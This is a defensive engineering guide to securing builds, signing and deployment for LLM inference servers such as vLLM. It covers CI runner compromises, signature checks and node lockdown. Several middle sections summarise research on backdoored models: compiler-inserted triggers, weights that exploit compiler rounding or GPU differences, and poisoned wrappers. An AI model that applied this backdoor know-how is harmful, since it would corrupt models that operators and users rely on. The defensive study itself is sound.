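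Malicious source code often needs no network access at build time. Fromager compiles it, the signing service signs the result, and the code runs on the inference node when the server imports it. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for training and running models. The extension registers as an optimiser, like many legitimate add-ons, and can then read and change the numbers that pass through the model. It opens no connections and starts no programs. To leak a training recipe, it hides the information in the model's weights or answers. None of the five malware scanners they tried flagged it. Rahaman and colleagues point out that signing and reproducible builds authenticate a package but don't show what it does to the model's data.

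Build code can also misuse whatever else is on the worker. According to an issue in Fromager's public tracker, build code runs with the same permissions as Fromager. It can read passwords for package registries from files and environment variables, and it can alter Fromager's installation. Without a network, it can't send a password out directly, but it could hide the password in the wheel or change Fromager so that a later step sends it once the network is back.

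In April 2026, *feat(build): add --build-isolation for sandboxed builds* (pavank63, 2026) proposed running each build as a temporary user who can't read the credential files. The build also wouldn't be able to see or signal other processes, and an operator could strip secrets from its environment variables. A companion design document (pavank63, 2026) leaves the protection off by default. Operators who already keep publishing passwords off the worker need it less.

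### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification that grades how well a build system protects its output. SLSA's *Tracks* lists 1.2 as the current version, and the *Build* page defines four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A consistent build process, and provenance that names the builder, the process and the main input | Mistakes, such as a release from code that isn't in the public repository |
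| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance, and users who check that it is authentic | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A platform on which builds can't influence one another and build steps can't reach the signing secrets | Tampering during the build |

SLSA's L0 is meant for development or test builds that run on the machine that built them. Kernels that a model server compiles at start-up fit that description, so they stay at L0 even if the server's container image reached L3.

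SLSA recommends L3 for most software releases and warns that reaching it usually takes significant changes to a build platform. The shared folder of compiler output in Fromager's example would not meet L3, because one build could influence the next.

L3 doesn't require a hermetic build. A build script may download code from anywhere, and the basic provenance has to name only the main input, so it may leave out most of a model server's dependencies. The build levels also don't assess the source code. Version 1.2 has a separate set of levels for how a project manages its source, but an L3 build can still produce a malicious package with valid provenance. An operator needs to use L3 and also cut off the build's network access, because L3 keeps attackers away from the signing key and cutting off the network keeps the build's inputs fixed.

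### Builds that need a GPU

Most compilation doesn't need a GPU, but timing kernels and testing the result do. GPU machines are expensive, so operators are more reluctant to delete and recreate them after every job.

The protection a GPU worker needs depends on what it sends back. A test worker returns results and logs, so it needs no permission to change the artifact. Red Hat's *[PyTorch][Upstream CI] Implement Test Infrastructure with Self-Hosted Runner* describes one that runs PyTorch's tests in containers on a machine with an Nvidia H200. A worker that times kernels can return a list of the fastest settings, and the compile step can reject any value outside the expected range. But a worker that starts vLLM to fill a compile cache returns programs that every replica will run, so it is part of the build and needs the same isolation as the machine that compiles the wheels.

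Machine-learning projects often keep their build machines running for months. GitHub runs a project's automated jobs on machines called runners. GitHub supplies runners, but a project can also attach its own, which are called self-hosted runners. According to Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, AI companies depend on self-hosted runners because GitHub's lack the computing power for many of their jobs. By default, a self-hosted runner keeps its files and background processes from one job to the next.

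In August 2023 Praetorian, a security company, reported how an outsider could have used such a runner to publish altered versions of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Anyone with one accepted contribution, even a corrected typo, could propose another change and have its code run on the machine without a maintainer's approval. The same runner handled release jobs, so code left on it could steal credentials from a later release job, including the token for uploading TensorFlow to PyPI. Praetorian did not carry out the attack.

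TensorFlow's maintainers responded by requiring approval for all outside changes and giving jobs on self-hosted runners read-only access to the repository. These measures depend on a maintainer noticing harmful code in a proposed change. Using a fresh machine for each job, which Praetorian also recommends, would have removed any code left behind by earlier jobs. Keeping release jobs off the self-hosted runner would have prevented an attacker there from getting the PyPI token.

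PyTorch had the same weakness. In 2023, researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski ran code on its self-hosted runners and obtained credentials they could have used to change its releases. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* reported the findings in early 2024, after Meta, PyTorch's original developer, told the researchers it considered the problem mitigated.

Renting runners from GitHub doesn't remove the risk either. Khan (2023), in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, found that GitHub had a badly configured self-hosted runner. An attacker could very probably have used it to add code to the base images of all GitHub's hosted runners, reaching every customer who used them. Deleting each runner after its job would not have protected those customers, because each new runner would have started from the altered image. GitHub paid Khan a $20,000 reward.

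### Packages that don't build cleanly

When pip builds a source distribution, its build isolation feature creates a temporary Python environment containing only the build tools that the package declares. This prevents conflicts between packages but does little for security, because the build script can still read the user's files and use the network.

Packages with GPU code often need build isolation turned off because they compile against the installed copy of PyTorch. Compiling against a different copy in a temporary environment could produce a library that crashes or gives wrong numbers. The install instructions for these packages include the `--no-build-isolation` flag. With this flag, the build uses whatever is installed on the machine, including tools the package never declared, so the same command can give different results on two machines.

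Fromager passes this option too, but only after it has created a separate environment for the package and installed a recorded set of tools there. The operator gets the matching PyTorch without letting the rest of the machine affect the build. (The `--build-isolation` option that pavank63 proposed for Fromager is a security restriction, despite the similar name.)

Some components have no public source code to rebuild. Nvidia distributes cuBLAS, its matrix library, and ptxas, its assembler, only as binaries. CUDA builds use Nvidia's compiler, so they can't meet Fromager's stated goal of building every package, dependency and build tool from source. Red Hat's claim that the chain contains no "uninspectable, prebuilt binary" can't hold for them either. Even in the pydantic-core example, the Rust compiler and the Python interpreter come already compiled from Red Hat's operating system.

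Fromager also has a setting, `pre_built`, for packages it can't compile. The first attempt to build pydantic-core failed because the package required version 1.76 of the Rust compiler and the container had 1.75. With `pre_built` on, Fromager downloaded the finished wheel from PyPI instead. The guide recommends this only temporarily, while debugging, and then uses a one-line patch to fix the build, since version 1.75 worked.

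If a component has no source, the operator can fetch one version and record its digest, as with downloaded kernels. Each `pre_built` setting is a line in a text file, so the exceptions are easy to list and review.

### Compilers that change the model

A compiler for neural networks rewrites the model's calculations, so a malicious compiler can add behaviour that the model's developers never trained. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by altering TVM, an open-source compiler, so that it adds a hidden check to every model it compiles. If the input contains a particular pattern, the compiled model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attack worked every time in the paper's tests and did not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Inspecting the training data or the weights can't reveal the check, because the compiler adds it afterwards.

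For text, the pattern can be the spacing between successive uses of "and". If a passage contains Q spacings and each can take K values, there are K^Q possible patterns, or log₂(K^Q) bits. The researchers' example has seven spacings of one to nine words, which gives 9^7 = 4,782,969 patterns, or about 22 bits. The chosen pattern doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data is very unlikely to contain it.

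Clifford and colleagues also write that a defender who knows the style of trigger couldn't find it by searching. That seems too strong for text, where trying all 4.8 million patterns at 1,000 test passages a second would take about 80 minutes. Their image trigger has 300 bits, which is too many to search, and a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger's style.

Examining the compiled program is also difficult. In one infected language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function that decompiled to 12,000 lines. The researchers conclude that users of safety-critical models should reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers they can't verify. Few operators of Nvidia GPUs could follow that advice, since it would rule out nvcc and TensorRT.

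Other tools that rewrite a model can do similar damage. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes reports of model files whose hidden branches appeared only when a program exported the model. Smith and Ingram add that attackers can exploit quantization, which converts weights to a smaller number format. An operator should run export and quantization tools in the build environment, with the same fixed versions and network restrictions as the compiler.

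More recent attacks use an uncompromised compiler and put the malicious part in the model's weights. They exploit rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder additions to make models run faster. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, tested torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime on ordinary models. The compiled outputs differed from the originals by less than about a millionth, and the predicted labels matched on all 100 sampled inputs.

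The researchers then built models that amplify those tiny differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect on any of their six models, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. They also found inputs on which compilation changed the predictions of 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of which had been tampered with. They had searched for inputs on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so this second result is less alarming than it sounds.

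*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Under Inductor, torch.compile's code generator, a trigger phrase produced the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time on average. When the same models ran on vLLM, the average fell to 55.3%. Each task had only two possible answers, so random answers would match the attacker's about 50% of the time. The attack therefore seems to transfer only partly to vLLM, with large differences between models. Retraining the later layers on a small trusted dataset reduced the success rate to 2% or less.

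The choice of GPU can also act as a trigger. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01 should add up to exactly 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. By adjusting a vision model's weights, the researchers could make it classify a chosen image differently on two GPUs, with success rates above 90% for nearly every pairing.

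Isolating the build does not protect against malicious weights, because the compiler is working correctly. The practical response is to test the compiled model for safety and quality, with production settings and on the production GPU type. A team that tests only the uncompiled model is testing a slightly different program from the one it deploys. Even these tests will probably miss a trigger that nobody knows to try, so the source of the weights still matters.

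### What a second build can reveal

A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce the same bytes. An operator can then build the software twice, on machines with separate credentials and administrators, and compare the digests. To get past this check, an intruder has to make the same change on both machines.

| Tampering | Does cutting the network stop it? | Does a second build reveal it? |
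|---|---|---|
| A build script downloads harmful code | Yes | No, if both builds download the same code |
| An intruder alters files on one build machine | No | Yes |
| One machine has a tampered compiler | No | Yes, if the other machine's compiler came from elsewhere |
| The compiler's source code is malicious | No | No |
| A package's source code is malicious | Only if the code needs a download during the build | No |
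| The weights exploit rounding in an honest compiler | No | No |

Red Hat describes Fromager's repeat builds as "Same inputs, same outputs". A saved build order guarantees the same collection of package versions, but not identical bytes. A compiler may write the date or the name of a temporary folder into its output, so the operator has to keep those values constant for a comparison of digests to be meaningful.

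Inductor's tuning chooses GPU kernels by timing them, so two untampered builds can make different choices when two variants are almost equally fast. The operator can avoid this by timing the variants once, saving the choices and using them in both builds.

If the bytes still don't match, the operator can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the answers. Both runs should use the same GPU type, since an A100 and an H100 round differently even when nobody has tampered with the model. A large difference may come from an ordinary bug rather than tampering. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines faults that make torch.compile produce wrong results without warning, including one that stopped the language model OLMo from training properly. Small differences are harder to judge because the operator has to allow for normal rounding, and models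 like those of Chen and colleagues stay within that allowance on inputs without the trigger.

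## Approving and verifying artifacts before deployment

The safest way to move finished software from the build environment to the inference nodes is by a single route through an internal registry, a server where the organisation stores the artifacts it deploys. The build environment writes to the registry and the nodes read from it, so the two never connect directly.

### One image, from build to node

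Suppose a team has built a vLLM image. The signing service uploads it to a part of the registry that production nodes can't read. The image consists of compressed layers and a manifest, a short file that lists the SHA-256 hash of each layer. The hash of the manifest is the image's digest, so changing one byte in any layer changes the digest.

The signing service signs the image's digest and attaches the provenance attestation. A test node downloads the image by its digest and runs the team's tests, such as checking that it can serve requests without a compiler present. If the image passes, an approver, which can be a person or an automated rule, signs a statement that this digest may run in production, and the registry copies the image to its production area.

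An engineer then writes the digest into the deployment file, which specifies what the cluster runs. Before the cluster starts a pod, it checks the signatures and the attestation again, because whoever edited the file may have skipped the earlier steps. The node downloads the image, recomputes the hashes and starts the container.

### What each check proves

A matching SHA-256 digest shows that the node has the same bytes that the approver accepted, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But the expected digest has to come from somewhere other than the registry, or an attacker who controls the registry could replace the image and the digest together.

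A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the digest. Anyone can create a key and make valid signatures with it, so the verifier has to specify whose signature to accept. For example, the command in IBM's *Signature verification* guide for its Granite models specifies the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

Attackers can steal signing keys. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes short-lived certificates as an alternative to permanent keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties each signature to an identity, such as a GitHub account or a specific build job. With short-lived certificates, there is no permanent key to steal, but someone who takes over the account or job can still sign.

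A provenance attestation proves which pipeline built the artifact, as long as nobody else can use the pipeline's signing key. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial technology company, checks images in its clusters. Block's checker reads the repository, commit, branch and build system from the signed data. Block tests the checker with an image that has a valid signature but the wrong build system, which the cluster must reject. A rule can also require that the image be built from a branch on which two people approve every change.

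Verifying an artifact does not prove that its source was harmless. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release of October 2026, so checking the signature would not have protected anyone.

The approver's signature can add only as much evidence about the contents as the tests and review provide. A reviewer will learn little from a list of every package in a server image, but can examine a shorter list of the dozen that changed since the last approved image, along with any new startup hooks. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommends unpacking important packages and comparing them with their public source code. In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the PyPI package contained malicious code that was not in the source on GitHub.

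### Admission checks

By default, Kubernetes runs whatever image a deployment file specifies. An admission controller is a program that Kubernetes calls before accepting a new pod. In the setup Kubernetes (2023) describes, the controller checks the image's signature before any node downloads the image and rejects the pod if the check fails.

The controller depends on the registry and often on a key service, so a fault in either can stop new pods from starting. Block allows ten seconds to check all the images in a request, and Kubernetes rejects the pod if the check doesn't finish in time. Block caches results for up to an hour so that starting hundreds of identical pods doesn't overload the key service, but it doesn't cache failures caused by a network fault.

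Block exempts the cluster's own system components, so Kubernetes can start them even when the checker is failing. This keeps the cluster running during a fault, but permission to create pods in that part of the cluster then needs strict control. Permission to edit the admission rules also needs strict control, because an intruder who can add an exception for their own image doesn't need to forge a signature.

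A single machine running Docker, as in vLLM's guide, has no admission controller. Its operator can instead verify the image's signature and then include the image's digest in the start command, so that Docker checks the digest when it downloads the image.

### Why a tag bypasses the gate

On Monday, the tag `vllm-server:latest` points to an image whose digest begins with 3f1a. The team tests and approves that image, and the deployment file refers to it by the tag. On Wednesday, a build uploads a new image whose digest begins with 9c07 and moves the tag to it. On Thursday, a node restarts, pulls `vllm-server:latest` from the registry, and starts the 9c07 image.

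Nobody approved the new image, 9c07, and the deployment file's history shows no change because nobody edited the file. If the cluster requires only the build pipeline's signature, it accepts the new image, because the same pipeline signed both that image and the previous one.

If the file contains `vllm-server@sha256:3f1a…` (with the full digest), Thursday's restart uses Monday's image, or fails with an error if somebody has deleted that image. Moving the tag has no effect. To deploy 9c07, an engineer has to edit the file, and a reviewer can see the edit.

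Attackers have made tags point to malicious code. Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" tags all pointed to malicious images. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), anyone who ran images with those tags during a period of about two and a half hours was affected. Attackers can also change tags that look like fixed versions. In March 2026, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, attackers changed 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action, which runs the Trivy scanner in GitHub build jobs.

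Even when an admission check works correctly, a tag can also let a node run an image that the controller didn't check. The controller looks up the tag and checks 3f1a, but the node looks it up again a few seconds later and may receive 9c07. Kyverno, an open-source admission controller, prevents this by replacing the tag in the pod's definition with a digest. Saved results can cause a similar problem. Block stores each result under the image reference, so a reference that contains only a tag could still count as approved up to an hour after the tag moves.

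### Weights and the files around them

The weights usually reach the node separately from the image, along with several smaller files, so checking the image does not check any of them. The tokenizer's files determine how text becomes tokens, and configuration files set the model's structure and default sampling settings. A chat template arranges the user's messages into a prompt, so anyone who can edit it can add an instruction to every request. Many services also use adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a base model's behaviour. Teams often replace adapters more frequently than the model itself.

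*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) demonstrates an attack that changed the output of fifteen language and vision-language deployments without altering their weights. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper, the code that prepares prompts and processes answers, and put matching hashes in a configuration file. The wrapper altered the answer only when both were present, so the attack was hard to find by scanning either file alone. The demonstration also requires a secret key supplied to the running server, which makes the attack more plausible for a malicious insider than for a stranger who publishes files. Signing the wrapper, configuration and weights together would reveal later changes to any of them, but Arif and colleagues note that public model sites rarely do this.

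In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which is designed for models made up of many files. The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged, and publishers can sign with company certificates, ordinary keys or Sigstore (OpenSSF, 2025).

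An organisation can use this method even if the publisher does not. The build environment downloads the whole Qwen3-0.6B repository at a fixed commit, checks the publisher's signature if there is one, tests the model and signs its own manifest. CoSAI recommends checking the files again immediately before the server loads them into memory. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing Qwen3-0.6B's 1.2 gigabytes takes less than a second and hashing 600 gigabytes of weights takes five minutes. Because OMS hashes files separately, eight parallel processes could reduce the five minutes to about 40 seconds if the storage is fast enough.

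An adapter that is safe with one base model may behave differently with another, and a new chat template can change how both the model and the adapter behave. The approver should therefore sign one record that lists the digests of the image, model, adapter, template and any compile cache that the team tested together.

### Model signing in 2026

Large publishers have started signing their models, but few deployments check the signatures automatically. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of models and containers, since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model site to do this. IBM signs its Granite models, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. An attacker who steals a publisher's account would then also get valid signatures on any models they upload.

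NIM, Nvidia's packaged model server, automatically checks the checksums of downloaded files. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* guide describes signature verification as a separate check that requires the operator to install another program. An operator who skips it knows that the download is intact but has not verified who published it.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an operator (a program that automates tasks in a cluster) that checks a model's signature before the model's server starts. The operator adds a container to the pod, and if the signature is wrong, that container fails and the server never runs. Sigstore describes the software as alpha, though Red Hat already ships an image of it.

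When someone creates a pod, the operator checks it only if it carries a particular label. Anyone who can create a pod can leave the label off, so the cluster also needs an admission rule that rejects unlabelled model servers. The model folder should be read-only for every production machine, or an intruder could change a file after the check but before the server loads it.

Evidence from other software suggests that publishers' policies will affect signing more than individual enthusiasm will. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered PyPI, Maven, Docker Hub and Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Maintainers who started signing tended to continue.

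A correctly signed model may not be the one that people run, because many users download a smaller, quantized copy made by a third party. The original signature doesn't cover that copy. The third party can sign the copy, but its signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the original weights.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the bytes, partly because the format has no field for the build environment. After supplying two missing details, including a compiler setting that affects rounding, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on ordinary x86 processors.

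A team that needs a quantized model for its service can convert the signed weights in its own build environment. It then knows every setting and can repeat the conversion on a second machine. The team also needs to record a digest of the calibration data, which guides how the conversion rounds each weight.

### Waiting before adopting a new release

A waiting period, also called a cooldown, keeps each new upstream release out of the build for several days. If the release is malicious, someone may discover this and have it withdrawn before the organisation installs it.

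The organisation can enforce the wait in a private mirror of PyPI that serves only approved versions, or in the installer. In pip 26.1, the option `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` limits pip to versions that have been on PyPI for at least seven days (InfoQ, 2026). The uv and Poetry installers have similar settings.

*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Datadog reports that the malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library, went undiscovered for about three hours. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default after a release before proposing it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this delay partly on a review of 21 incidents, most of which a cooldown could have blocked.

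These reviews cover only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably overstate the benefit. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware until the waiting period has passed.

The main drawback is that the wait also delays urgent fixes. If a project fixes a flaw on Monday, a seven-day wait leaves affected servers vulnerable until at least the following Monday. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that attacks now arrive within hours of a fix, and sometimes before it.

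Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the wait. The exemption is necessary, but an attacker who controls a project can present a malicious release as an urgent fix. A person should compare each security update with the previous version before letting it through early, and the update should still go through the same build, tests and signing as any other release.

LiteLLM sends fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry before it publishes them. Waiting to deploy these private releases is less useful, because fewer outsiders can examine them in the meantime.

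*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install the malicious version first. The March attack on LiteLLM gives this objection some support, since people discovered the malware after it crashed a machine on which it was installed. But security companies also scan new releases without using them in production, and they can do so while everyone else waits. The essay proposes instead that the package index hold each release in a public queue before distributing it. That would protect people who never change their settings, and the public notice could alert a project's maintainers to a release they didn't make.

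Few projects had set a Dependabot cooldown before GitHub made it a default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, or about 9%, had adopted one. The most common setting was seven days.

### Who may approve and deploy

If a build worker's credentials permitted deployment, a malicious build script could deploy its own image to production without approval. Each stage from build to deployment should therefore have only the permissions it needs.

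| Who holds the credential | What it permits | What it must not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Build worker | Writing output to temporary storage | Signing, approving or deploying |
| Signing service | Uploading candidates and signing their provenance | Approving or deploying |
| Approver | Signing an approval for a digest | Changing the image or the admission rules |
| Deployment service | Choosing which approved digest runs | Building, approving or changing the admission rules |
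| Inference node | Reading approved artifacts | Writing to the registry |

The person who wrote a change shouldn't be its only approver. For routine updates, an automated rule can approve a digest if the provenance is correct, the tests pass and every new package has passed the waiting period. A person should decide whether to approve an update that includes an exception to the waiting period, a new startup hook, a component without source code or a new model.

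After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* set out a plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, with short-lived credentials for publishing. This limits what a compromised scanner can reach, but gives much less protection against someone who controls the repositories that define those jobs. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in the October attack, one stolen token gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

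Requiring a second person to approve an artifact doesn't help if the attacker can act as both people. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to both push and approve the malicious packages. Production approval should therefore use a different login from the source repository and require the approver to touch a physical security key each time, since an attacker can't copy that key from a log file or a developer's laptop.

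## Locking down the inference image and node

An approved image can still contain a package installer, run as root (the administrator account) and download unapproved code after it starts. To prevent this, the build team leaves out anything that serving doesn't need, and the operator configures the node so that nobody can add it later.

### A two-stage image for vLLM

The Dockerfile for a locked-down vLLM server can have two stages. The build stage starts from Nvidia's "devel" image, which has the compilers and header files. The runtime stage starts from the smaller "base" image for the same CUDA version. All the work takes place in the build environment:

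1. In the build stage, pip installs vLLM and its dependencies from a lock file, and accepts only wheels that match the recorded digests.
2. The command `vllm download-kernels` adds FlashInfer's compiled kernels to the same Python environment.
3. A worker with the production GPU type starts a server from this stage, sends it test requests and saves the compile cache. This is a separate job because Docker normally can't use a GPU during a build.
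4. The runtime stage installs a Python interpreter and a few system libraries, then copies in the packages and the compile cache.
5. A final check rejects the image if it contains a compiler, an installer or an unapproved startup hook.

The GPU driver stays out of the image. It belongs to the host, and Nvidia's container software makes it available inside the container.

| What the runtime stage needs | What happens without it |
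|---|---|
| The Python interpreter, same version and path | The copied environment can't start Python |
| Installed packages, including the CUDA libraries and both FlashInfer kernel packages | Imports fail, or FlashInfer tries to download or compile kernels |
| System libraries that the packages load by name | The server fails at start-up or on the first request that needs one |
| The compile cache, including Triton's compiled driver.c | Triton looks for gcc and the server stops |
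| Root certificates | Encrypted connections to internal services fail |

Files outside the package directory are the easiest to forget. *[Docker] Non-root support for vllm-openai; add opt-in vllm-openai-nonroot target* (TheDuyIT, 2026) fixed such a problem in vLLM's Dockerfile. The installer uv had put the Python interpreter in the root user's home directory. The environment in `/opt/venv` depended on that copy, which other users couldn't read. The change moved the interpreter to `/opt/uv`.

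The packages must also be in the same directory in both stages. If they move, the server no longer finds its compile cache and tries to compile again, which fails in an image without gcc.

### What comes along with a copied environment

Copying all of `/opt/venv` is the quickest way to move the packages, but it also copies any installers and build tools in that directory. vLLM's build creates its environment with uv's `--seed` option, which installs pip, so a full copy puts an installer on the inference node. The copy can also include ptxas, which is part of Triton's package, and ninja, which is often installed as a Python package.

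Startup hooks are copied the same way. Setuptools, a common packaging library, installs a harmless `.pth` file that Python executes every time it starts. If a malicious package left a similar file in the build stage, Python would run the copied file on every node. Most kinds of vLLM plugin also load automatically if their package is installed, so a plugin added to the build stage for testing could end up running inside the production server.

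A cleaner method is to install the wheels into an empty directory with pip's `--target` option and copy only that directory into the inference image, which leaves pip out. Wheels can contain `.pth` files, `.start` files and `sitecustomize` modules, so the build script should still list all of these and compare the list with an approved one.

Deleting unwanted files in a later image layer at the end of a single-stage build only hides them from the running container. Anyone who downloads the image still gets the earlier layer, including any password the build left there.

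vLLM's official image keeps uv and a writable uv cache in its runtime stage for installing the add-on packages described in vLLM's Docker guide. Operators who extend the image therefore start with more tools than they need. A production build should install the add-on packages in its own build stage.

### Removing unused files

Even a carefully copied image contains many files that the server never opens. PyTorch, for example, includes code for training as well as for serving. Zhang and colleagues, whose deletions removed 66% to 99% of known vulnerabilities, found that unused files made up as much as 80% of a container's size and increased the time needed to get it running by up to 370%.

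Machine-learning packages accounted for most of the unused data, while general-purpose packages accounted for most of the reported vulnerabilities. Trimming PyTorch therefore mainly saves space and start-up time, whereas leaving out operating-system packages eliminates more of the reported vulnerabilities.

The tool, a modified version of Cimplifier, works on whole files. This makes it suitable for any programming language, but it keeps an entire library even if the program uses only one function from it. Some other tools can remove unused functions, but each handles only certain languages, and machine-learning software mixes several.

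The main risk is deleting something the server needs. Zhang and colleagues first tried DockerSlim, a popular tool for shrinking containers, but it removed so many necessary GPU libraries that the containers stopped working. The original Cimplifier also failed on some of the more complex tasks. Even a tool that correctly records every file used during testing will delete files that the test requests never used, so an operator needs requests as varied as those in the test for leftover compilation.

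Only four of the 15 containers served models, and the others trained or tuned them. All the images are older than vLLM's first release, so the percentages are only a rough guide to a current server. For most teams, leaving out whole packages is safer, because their declared dependencies give some warning of what will break.

### Restrictions on the node

Five restrictions limit what an intruder can do with the finished image. vLLM's defaults conflict with all of them to some degree.

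| Restriction | What it blocks | vLLM default to change |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user account | Changes to system files and root's files | The official image runs as root |
| A read-only file system | Changes to the server, kernels and weights | vLLM writes caches to its home directory, and the sample commands mount the model folder writable |
| No execution from writable directories | Uploaded programs and compiled libraries | Triton and FlashInfer save compiled libraries in cache folders |
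| Outbound connections only to named services | Downloads of tools and transfers of weights or keys to outsiders | vLLM downloads models and can fetch media from addresses in users' requests |
| Credentials only for serving | Access to other systems | The sample commands pass in a Hugging Face token |

Since May 2026, the official vLLM image has included a non-root account, `vllm`, with user ID 2000 and group ID 0. Operators can run the container under this account with `--user 2000:0` or build the `vllm-openai-nonroot` version, which uses it by default. The developers kept root as the default in the standard image so that existing deployments wouldn't break.

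The new `vllm` account can edit `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, so an intruder could try to add an account with root's powers. The image gives every member of group 0, including `vllm`, this access to support Kubernetes platforms, such as Red Hat's OpenShift, that give each container an arbitrary user number. A read-only file system prevents the edit, and the Kubernetes setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a process from gaining root's powers through such an account. The server doesn't need to edit the list because user 2000 already has an entry in it.

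Some of vLLM's sample commands also weaken the container's isolation. The AMD GPU commands turn off seccomp, the Linux filter that blocks dangerous system calls, and add a permission that lets one process inspect another's memory. The Nvidia command lets the container share the memory area that the host's processes use to communicate. vLLM can instead run with `--shm-size`, which gives the container its own area.

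**Storage.** The operator can mount the weights and compile cache read-only and give the server a temporary directory for other files. By default, Docker forbids execution in temporary directories created with `--tmpfs`. Kubernetes's usual temporary volume has traditionally had no such setting, so the operator may need a security profile, such as an AppArmor profile, to block execution from that path.

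The compile cache can make these two storage rules hard to combine. If the server can't work with a read-only cache, it needs a temporary copy in a directory that is both writable and executable, which an intruder could also use. FlashInfer's saved timings are less of a problem because they contain settings rather than programs, so they can go in a directory that forbids execution.

With the weights in a local folder, the operator can set `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` and block network connections to Hugging Face. If a vLLM server accepts images, audio or video, a user can send a link instead of a file, and the server fetches whatever is at that address. A malicious link could point to an internal service or to the cloud metadata service. Setting `--allowed-media-domains` restricts these downloads to named sites, and `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` stops an approved site from redirecting the server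 elsewhere. A network rule should also block the metadata address, in case somebody forgets the option on one server.

vLLM's processes communicate through a PyTorch system that has no authentication or encryption and by default listens on every network interface, even when the model runs on one machine. A firewall should therefore block outside traffic to every port except the one that receives requests.

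That port also needs protection. vLLM's `--api-key` option covers only some of the server's URL paths. Someone without the key can still run the model through `/invocations` or stop it from answering with `/pause`. vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives all requests first and forwards only those for approved paths.

A server that loads its weights from a local folder doesn't need a Hugging Face token. The node's container runtime downloads the image, so the registry password can stay outside the container. Most model servers never call the Kubernetes API, so their pods can set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` to keep the service account token out. A gateway's provider keys should stay on the gateway, not on the GPU nodes behind it.

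### Features that load code after deployment

A model server with a minimal image can still accept new code through its ordinary features. Some model repositories on Hugging Face include Python files that define the model's structure, and vLLM downloads and runs them if `--trust-remote-code` is set, which it isn't by default. If a service depends on such a model, the build team should review the files at one fixed commit and package them with the weights. The loading function in PyTorch Hub, another way of sharing models, downloads a GitHub repository and runs its code by default.

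Weight files in pickle format can run code as the server loads them. The safetensors format is safer because it stores only numbers and their descriptions, and the `--load-format safetensors` option prevents vLLM from falling back to pickle. A team that receives pickle files can convert them to safetensors in an isolated part of the build environment.

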